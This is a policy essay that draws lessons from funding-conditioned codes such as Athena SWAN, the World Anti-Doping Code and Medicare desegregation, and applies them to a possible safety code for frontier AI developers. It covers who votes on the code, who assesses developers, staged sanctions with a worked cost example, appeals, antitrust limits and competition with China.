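Few medical schools had taken much interest in the Athena SWAN charter before the announcement. Applications then rose sharply, years before the funder had to turn anyone away. In *Effect of Athena SWAN Funding Incentives on Women's Research Leadership*, Ovseiko, Taylor and colleagues (2020) found that the number of women in mid-level leadership posts at the research centres and the share of funding that went to women both rose rapidly after the announcement.

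This is a before-and-after comparison, with no group of similar centres exempt from the condition. Women were moving into senior medical posts anyway, and a university can put more women's names on a bid much faster than it can change who gets promoted. The rise in applications is easier to attribute to the funding, because it closely followed the announcement and the award was exactly what the funder had asked for.

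The funder dropped the requirement in September 2020, during a government drive to cut bureaucracy in research. Universities had long complained about the work that applications took. The charter survived, but it is unclear whether women's gains depended on the funding requirement, because the pandemic was disrupting universities at the time and the charter's managers changed the application process the following year.

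Responsible Care added outside checks without tying funding to them, and emissions did not respond. Athena SWAN already had outside checks, and applications rose once funding was tied to them. The comparison is loose because writing an application is far easier than rebuilding a chemical plant, but it fits the evidence from the sectors in the table.

### Uniform rules come sooner than better outcomes

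WADA could report that every signatory had written rules that complied with its code by 2022, but nobody knows whether doping has fallen. Private security has a common code but no record of the people guards injure. This is partly because the adoption of a code is easier to count than its effects, so the lack of data on outcomes does not show that the codes failed.

Even when countries adopt the same code, bringing their laws into line with it takes time if parliaments are involved. Sport-Express' *ВАДА не планирует сразу вводить санкции против 60-70 стран* (2026) quotes WADA's president, Witold Bańka, as saying that 60 to 70 countries had not yet done this for the Code that takes effect on 1 January. He blamed slow legislatures in some cases and said WADA would offer help before considering penalties.

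The rapid desegregation of American hospitals under Medicare is a strong counterexample. The rule required the outcome itself, and any visitor could see whether black and white patients shared a ward. A code that requires a testing plan or a training course leaves several steps between compliance and the result people care about.

### Self-declaration overstates compliance

This pattern is the best measured, because outsiders later checked the organisations' claims. Government assessors found that most of the defence contractors they inspected fell short of a standard that all of them had promised to meet. About one in five English maternity trusts had to repay money they had claimed. Neither group is a random sample of organisations, but organisations in both of these very different sectors overstated their compliance.

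Outside assessors make mistakes too, as the 42 percent figure for hospitals shows. They probably make more when the organisation under inspection chooses and pays them, though nobody has compared these assessors with others closely enough to be sure.

Anonymous surveys are an exception. The elite American athletes whom Davoren and colleagues surveyed admitted to far more doping than testers catch. In 2021 the US anti-doping agency sanctioned 32 of the 3,229 athletes it tested. People seem to report breaches more candidly when their answers have no consequences, so the payment attached to a self-declaration is probably what distorts it. The wording of the question also matters. Sagoe and colleagues warn that terms such as "illegal drugs" may discourage honest answers, and that a quarter of the studies they reviewed did not print their exact question or reported results that did not match it.

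### Funders rarely withdraw all the money

Funders in several sectors rarely withdraw all public money. Medicare almost never ends a hospital's payments, and NIH left the University of California's other research alone after the Cline case. Sports bodies prefer other penalties. Mehr News' *آژانس مبارزه با دوپینگ روسیه همچنین در فهرست سیاه وادا است* lists the main consequences in 2026 for Russia's anti-doping agency and the international bodybuilding federation. They include loss of posts at WADA, supervised testing and, for Russian athletes, no national flag. None of them is a cut in public funding.

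Withdrawal is rare, which could mean that the threat is empty or that it works. Kenya's case suggests that whether it works depends on how believable the next step is. After more than a year of slow progress, Kenya's anti-doping agency acted within weeks of a formal notice. WADA (2025) then set a deadline and announced that, if Kenya missed it, a new notice would follow "without the need for a further decision" by the Executive Committee. That removed one vote at which a powerful member could ask for more time.

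The exceptions arose from political disputes. The United States has withheld its entire WADA contribution three years running, and President Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products a day after the company refused the Pentagon's terms. Neither cutoff followed a failed inspection under an agreed code. These are only two cases, but they suggest that officials find it easier to cut off money over a political dispute than over a failed inspection.

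### Loss of access can matter more than loss of money

Most of the evidence on the effect of threatening exclusion comes from sport, and much of it from one country. Such threats led Russia's sports ministry to pay the national athletics federation's fine and Kenya's government to promise money for anti-doping work. For a hospital, exclusion and loss of funding are nearly the same, because losing Medicare means losing most patients over 65 along with the payments for them.

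However, exclusion has not made Russia's anti-doping agency compliant, 11 years after WADA first declared it in breach. According to Sport-Express, Russia passed a law in 2026 to fix a fault that WADA had raised in 2022, so the pressure may have improved the law but not yet produced a trusted programme.

Russia's exclusion from competition is weakening. Axon, in *Trust in Russian anti-doping system remains 'very limited', WADA chief says*, reports that the IOC provisionally lifted its suspension of the Russian Olympic Committee in July 2026 and that several federations now let Russians compete. That suspension concerned sports bodies in occupied parts of Ukraine, not doping. WADA cannot clear the Russian anti-doping agency without an audit in Moscow, and Bańka says it is too dangerous to send a team while drones are landing there. Russians are therefore returning to competition before WADA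 has cleared their testing system. An access penalty lasts only as long as the organisations that control access enforce it, and they may lift it for reasons unrelated to compliance.

### The payer can turn the money to other ends

The American dispute with WADA is the clearer of the two cases, and the other is the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Both are recent and involve the U.S. government, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

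WADA's experience shows that a payer's influence is limited because other payers can absorb one large refusal for a while, though apparently not indefinitely. By September 2026 WADA had received 88 percent of the year's government dues, according to A Mile A Minute. Very few governments could put it under similar pressure, since Botswana and Benin each owe $1,365 a year while the United States owes almost $4 million. In February, Bańka told AP that WADA was "financially very stable" and that the missing American money was not its biggest problem. By November its chief operating officer, Stuart Kemp, was warning the board that the consequences could be severe if the shortfalls built up.

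The states that wrote the UNESCO anti-doping convention anticipated this danger. Article 18 bans attaching "political, economic or other conditions" to contributions to the convention's voluntary fund, which helps countries run anti-doping programmes. The article on WADA's much larger core budget contains no such ban.

Using funding conditions for a second purpose is not always an abuse. Requiring hospitals to desegregate had little to do with paying for older people's health care, but the requirement applied equally to every hospital and protected patients. Some of the American demands on WADA, by contrast, mainly protected the United States as a funder.

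## How a funding-backed code for a few AI developers could be designed

About 700 sports bodies and anti-doping agencies have signed the World Anti-Doping Code, and the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules apply to tens of thousands of companies. A code for frontier AI developers might have six signatories. Each company would have a large share of the industry's votes, and a government that cut off one of them would lose much of its choice of supplier. But one team of assessors could visit all six regularly, which the Pentagon's team could not do with its contractors.

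The developers earn nearly all their income from private customers, so the public money at stake is small. They also replace their models every few months, while WADA's procedure can take almost 14 months to reach a sanction. By then, an AI developer would probably have stopped selling the model that broke the rules. The US government is by far the largest public buyer, and there is no counterpart to the Olympic movement to balance its influence. Some competitors are in China and would probably never sign.

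### Five proposals from 2026

Each of the main American proposals contains parts of a joint safety code with a funding condition, but none is a complete one. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) came closest to a funding condition in a letter to President Trump on 11 May. ARI wanted to limit federal contracts to developers that had completed a government evaluation and received a "greenlight for release". The evaluation would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Anthropic had recently built Mythos, a model that could make complex cyberattacks easier, as Godoy reported in *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*.

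OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that already tests some models, evaluate the most capable ones before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. Agencies could not run unevaluated frontier systems on government machines or buy products that rely on them for sensitive work. This sets a low bar for eligibility, because a developer would only have to undergo the evaluation, whereas under ARI's letter it would have to pass.

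That same month, Tillipman proposed that CAISI publish the standards, accredited private assessors do the testing, and the NSA put classified details of threats in a confidential annex.

In July, members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which relies on fines. It would require the largest developers to hire a licensed private verifier that reports on them at least every six months. By August, Americans for Responsible Innovation had moved in the same direction. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* calls for a statute under which a federal regulator sets minimum standards and checks compliance itself.

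| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who assesses | Can the government stop a release? | What a developer can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARI letter, May | NIST and CAISI | Government, advised by CAISI | Only by withholding contracts | Federal contracts |
| OpenAI, June | CAISI, working with developers | CAISI, plus certified private assessors | No | Sales to agencies; other penalties unspecified |
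| Tillipman, June | CAISI, with classified annexes | Accredited private assessors | Not proposed | Federal business, where agencies rely on the standard |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Commerce Department | Licensed private verifiers | Yes, in an emergency | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| ARI blueprint, August | Federal regulator | Government first, private verifiers perhaps later | Yes, in an emergency | Penalties set by statute |

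### Who votes on the text

An AI code could adapt WADA's amendment rule by requiring a majority of the government votes and a majority of the developers' votes for any change. With only six developers, a simple majority and a two-thirds majority both take four votes. Three companies could therefore block any change under either rule, and three might plausibly prefer weaker tests.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that "those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them". It adds that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own safety commitments, or worked around them, in the past two years. ARI's August blueprint accepts that developers have the deepest expertise and should advise the regulator, but opposes letting them write the standards.

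If the government writes the text alone, it can also rewrite it alone after an election or a dispute with a supplier. But the formal author does not necessarily control the content. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology on OpenAI's blueprint, points out that CAISI would develop its measurements together with the companies it measures. Those companies would therefore help define what counts as dangerous. Khan recommends publishing the methods, having independent experts validate them, and leaving the final wording to the public body.

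A compromise might give developers, government and independent researchers one block of votes each, following the three-block structure of the private security code. Agencies that buy AI would stay out of the government block, so that contract disputes did not lead to changes in the code. All three blocks would have to approve changes to the main duties, but developers would only advise on the tests. The developers' best objection is that the tests determine how much the duties cost. A right to have a scientific panel review disputed tests would partly address this objection.

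### What goes in the annexes

The core text should contain the rules that will still make sense in five years, such as the duties to admit assessors, report incidents and correct faults, along with the sanctions and the right of appeal. Test methods and danger thresholds belong in annexes that a small committee can change quickly. The FRONTIER Act requires a review of the rules for developers' safety frameworks only once a year, which may be too slow because several generations of models can appear in that time.

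That bill also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and lets officials raise this threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to get the same abilities with less computing, dangerous models could fall below the threshold. ARI's blueprint starts with the same threshold but would have the regulator adjust it regularly and eventually replace it with a definition based on what a model can do.

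This division is risky because a committee can change what the code means without amending its text. A sunset would limit that power, for instance by making an annex lapse after six months unless the full board confirmed it. Secrecy also needs a limit. Tillipman would keep the test prompts and scoring rules confidential, but wants the standard itself to be visible enough for companies, Congress and courts to understand.

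Some definitions will take longer to settle than the political timetable allows. Khan notes that a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. A code could start with a list of example incidents, such as the theft of a model or a model's escape from a test environment, and extend it as new cases occur.

### Assessors and their fees

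Khan asks why OpenAI and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act rely heavily on private assessors. Governments usually hire private assessors when there are too many organisations for officials to inspect, but there are only about five leading AI developers. ARI's blueprint lists five areas of risk, so examining six developers in each would take 30 examinations per round. Officials could probably manage that, and a developer could not replace them with a more lenient firm.

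The main difficulty is hiring staff. Khan estimates that an earlier House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and thinks finding experts would be harder than paying for computing, because AI companies pay so much more. Most people who know how to test these models have worked for the companies that build them, so any government team would need rules on conflicts of interest and on staff moving between government and those companies.

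ARI would begin with government examiners only. If a market of competent private verifiers develops, a developer would later face two examinations in each area, one by the government and one by a verifier of its choice. In the last phase, the government would assign the second verifier instead of examining every developer itself, though it would always conduct some examinations.

ARI would also route all fees through a fund that the regulator runs, rotate the verifiers, and cap the share of a verifier's income that can come from one developer. A cap is hard to set in such a small market. A verifier that works for all six developers at equal fees gets about 17 percent of its fee income from each, and one that works for three gets 33 percent. A 20 percent cap would exclude any verifier that works for fewer than five of the six, unless it had other business.

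Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would choose its own verifier from those the government licenses. The bill would protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, which might persuade firms to enter the market. ARI would accept limited protection while the government also examines the developer, but would end that protection once the public depends on the private examination. That seems right, since a verifier that risks nothing by missing a fault has less reason to look for it.

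Assessors can also miss deadlines. OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI did not finish in time. Khan objects that this would weaken the rule most when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. A code could allow, for example, three extra weeks and then let the developer use a second accredited assessor.

### A missed assessment, step by step

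Contracts are the easiest public benefit to tie to a code because, as Khan notes, the government fully controls its own purchasing and needs no new authority. But loans and access to federal sites are worth more to a developer.

Suppose a developer sells $52 billion of AI services a year, or $1 billion a week, at a 20 percent profit. The code requires a six-week assessment before each major release. The developer misses the deadline and releases its new model anyway, because it expects waiting to cut sales by 5 percent. It would lose $50 million of sales and $10 million of profit a week, or $60 million of profit over the six weeks. If it later decides to comply, it has to withdraw the model from general sale for six weeks and would lose the same amount of profit. It plans to replace the model after 26 weeks.

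The government can withhold three benefits. It buys 1 percent of the developer's services, which brings in $2 million of profit a week. It has lent the developer $13 billion at two percentage points below the market rate, which saves $5 million a week. And it leases the developer a site where a second data centre is about to open, and each week of delay there would cost $10 million in profit.

| Weeks after the breach | Sanction | Loss per week | Total loss so far |
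|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Public notice and time to correct the breach | none | none |
| 5–8 | No new government orders, half of its government work | $1 million | $4 million |
| 9–16 | All government work stops | $2 million | $20 million |
| 17–20 | The loan also moves to the market rate | $7 million | $48 million |
| 21–26 | The second data centre also stays closed | $17 million | $150 million |

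A missed deadline is visible to everyone, so p, the chance that someone finds the breach, is 1. If the government could withhold only its purchases, the developer would lose $40 million over the 26 weeks. Ignoring the code would be cheaper than complying, even if the developer were certain that the government would act (q = 1). Ending all purchases on the first day would raise the loss only to $52 million, still less than the cost of complying. With the loan and the site included, L is $150 million, and complying is cheaper if the developer estimates q to be above 0.4.

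The order of the steps also matters, because a government may hesitate to keep a finished data centre closed when the builders, the power company and the town would all object. If the loan moved to the market rate in week 5 instead of week 17, the loss would reach the same $150 million without the data centre having to stay closed.

The result is sensitive to the cost of waiting. If a delay cut sales by only 2 percent, waiting would cost $24 million, and the threat to purchases would be enough on its own if q were above 0.6. Private customers might also leave a company on a public list of defaulters, which would add to L. Still, the case for tying the code to loans and sites is fairly strong for any developer that expects a delay to be expensive. The current federal programme for data centres has no such condition, so the government would have to add one before signing the agreements.

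A fine could have the same effect. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer that denied its verifier access for 26 weeks could be fined up to $182 million for a single continuing violation. The bill's penalty for defying an emergency order, up to $10 million a day, could reach the $60 million in six days.

### Appeals and publication

Sanctions could become too weak to make a developer comply if an appeal suspends them. If the developer in the example won an eight-week pause at the start, its total loss before it replaced the model would fall from $150 million to $34 million, well below the cost of complying. An AI code therefore should not copy WADA, whose disputed sanctions normally take effect only after the court rules. It would be better to keep the sanctions in force during an appeal and repay the developer with interest if it wins. Because repayment cannot bring back lost customers,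 an independent panel should decide the appeal within two or three weeks, and before any step as hard to reverse as closing a site.

Developers currently have few ways to challenge the government's decisions. Tillipman notes that the June executive order on reviewing models creates no enforceable rights, and that a protest over a contract might not extend to the classified benchmark behind it. Other proposals include emergency powers but give developers more protection. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order to suspend a model would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless renewed, and the developer could request a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. ARI's blueprint would limit the government more, with an order lapsing after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it.

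Publication helps keep both the government and the developer honest. If only officials know that a deadline has passed, they can quietly ignore it, and q falls. In its May letter, ARI asked for a public catalogue of methods and findings, with exceptions for trade secrets and dangerous details. But in June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the executive order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tillipman cites.

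Khan objects that under OpenAI's plan, the developer would write its own safety framework, write the report on it and decide what to redact. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this. Developers would publish a redacted version of the verifier's report within 30 days, and the Commerce Department could inspect the full report if another official thought the redactions went too far. Readers without access to the technical findings should still be able to learn who assessed a model, when, and whether any correction is overdue.

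### Antitrust limits on rivals writing rules together

Competitors who write safety rules together could break the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. If an agreement's only purpose is to limit output, courts condemn it without examining its effects. If a restriction is part of genuine cooperation, they weigh its benefits against its harms. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court would view an agreement to slow down together very differently from one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own schedule. A safety motive may not help, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

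Antitrust law gives competing AI developers more freedom to share safety warnings than to agree on release conditions. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares AI with cybersecurity, where a 2014 government statement reassured companies that they could exchange technical information about threats. Sharing incident reports, model weaknesses and defensive techniques resembles that exchange. Talks on release timing, training investment, deployment conditions and technical standards carry more antitrust risk, and a joint code would need to cover at least the last two.

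Developers disagree about whether they need an antitrust exemption to discuss safety with each other. Amodei wants a narrow waiver, while OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the companies could already discuss safety without one, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

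Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, and one recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. But many of the experts would welcome official guidance. The Biden administration withdrew the federal guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. The agencies had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*.

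The most practical route is probably a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. The department recently revived the practice (Phelan, Folio and Worth, *What To Know As DOJ Antitrust Biz Review Letters Return*, 2026). Such a letter does not stop private plaintiffs from suing, and one has already sued over alleged coordination among leading developers to slow AI progress, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

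The antitrust risk would be lower if the government wrote the code, because companies that openly lobby a public body for a rule have broad protection under antitrust law. A code that developers vote on needs more care. It could specify what assessors must test but let each developer choose its own release date, and officials could chair the meetings and publish the minutes.

### Developers outside the scheme

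A developer that sells nothing to the government and needs no public land or loans can ignore a funding condition. OpenAI's proposed ban on products that rely on unevaluated models would affect some of these companies through their customers. A flow-down term in site leases would affect others by requiring data centre operators on federal land to impose the code on anyone who trains a frontier model there. Developers could respond by training elsewhere, perhaps abroad, and only a law would cover those still outside the code.

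Smaller developers, by contrast, worry that the code will apply to them. The proposals set different thresholds. ARI's May letter would cover a start-up that spent $400 million on computing for training in the past year and earned $20 million, because spending $100 million on computing or earning $500 million from AI would be enough. The August blueprint would cover the start-up only if it had also trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations. The FRONTIER Act's audit and verification duties would not apply to the start-up, because its revenue is too low for either of the bill's two higher tiers.

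Critics of the White House accord fear that rules will favour the largest companies, and a code would raise the same concern. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, called Amodei's proposal part of an effort by established companies to shape regulation. Khan compares audits to a toll that a start-up pays when it reaches the frontier.

A code can reduce the burden on smaller developers by publishing its standards free of charge, setting fees in proportion to revenue and giving those developers a seat on the drafting body. It cannot remove the burden entirely, because a company that trains a model able to help build a pathogen should have it tested whatever the company's size.

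Developers that publish their models' weights need different treatment. They cannot withdraw a model or, as Khan points out, see the incidents it causes, so they could not make the correction in the worked example. The code would have to require the whole assessment before publication and judge the model as it would behave after users had removed its safeguards. Open developers will object that this is a heavier burden than closed companies carry, but the difference is justified because a closed company can still correct a mistake after release.

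### Use by several governments

If governments in Europe, Japan and Canada tied their purchases to the same code, developers would have more money at stake. In the worked example, foreign purchases equal to the American ones would double the loss from purchases alone to $80 million. The expected loss would exceed the $60 million cost of complying if the developer put the chance of joint action above three in four. Getting several governments to act together is difficult, and each would be tempted to let the others bear the loss of a supplier.

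Shared assessments are an easier place to start. OpenAI favours common audit standards that several jurisdictions accept, and compatible safety frameworks among democracies. A developer could then undergo one assessment instead of four. Khan warns that a single set of standards is also easier for industry to influence. Foreign governments may hesitate to rely on American assessments whose main findings are classified. Those governments would need a vote on the text and the right to send their own assessors.

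### Political misuse and competition with China

After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, developers have reason to fear that officials would use a code against them for purposes other than safety. In its May letter, ARI proposed that when an agency is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with a developer, the agency's reviewers should stand aside from reviews of that developer's models. This rule is sensible, but it covers only reviewers, not the officials who cancel contracts.

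Contract terms may offer more protection. A lease or loan agreement could state that the government may withdraw the benefit only after a published finding that the developer broke the code, and the developer could sue if officials ignored that condition. Ordinary purchasing contracts give weaker protection because the government can normally end them for its own convenience. The FRONTIER Act would also limit officials' discretion by making its emergency procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

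Fear of falling behind China has already weakened one review scheme. Tillipman recalls that it was the loudest public objection to the draft of the June executive order, and that the signed version cut the government's early access to models from 90 days to 30. A six-week assessment before public release would delay sales, but the developer could keep using the model for its own research, so the American lead in research would shrink by much less than six weeks. The lead could shrink more if the code also restricted internal use, which both ARI's blueprint and the FRONTIER Act cover. A code that makes developers protect their models' weights would also help preserve the lead by making the models harder for a rival state to steal.

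### A funding condition or a statute

A statute would bind developers that don't want public money, and Congress could set fines as high as the danger warranted. It would also be harder to undo than an executive order, which is why even ARI's May letter called on Trump to work with Congress on a law.

Getting a law passed is the problem. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors but has been in committee since 23 July. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A president could add a safety condition to new loans and leases much sooner.

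A weak statute could also leave less protection than there is now. The FRONTIER Act would override parts of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Khan, writing about OpenAI's similar plan, warns of a gap if Congress cancels state laws before the federal standards and assessors exist. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* criticises the bill for leaving out the whistleblower protections of an earlier draft. This omission is serious because insiders started most of the fraud cases over defence contractors' cybersecurity.

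Funding conditions can work alongside a statute. The FRONTIER Act contains no federal purchasing condition, but it would leave states free to set rules for their own AI purchases. A state could therefore keep buying only from developers that met a stricter code, even after the federal law had replaced the state's safety statute. The federal government could also attach stricter conditions to its loans and sites. The statute would set the minimum for all developers, and the cheapest loans would go only to those that accept more demanding assessments.
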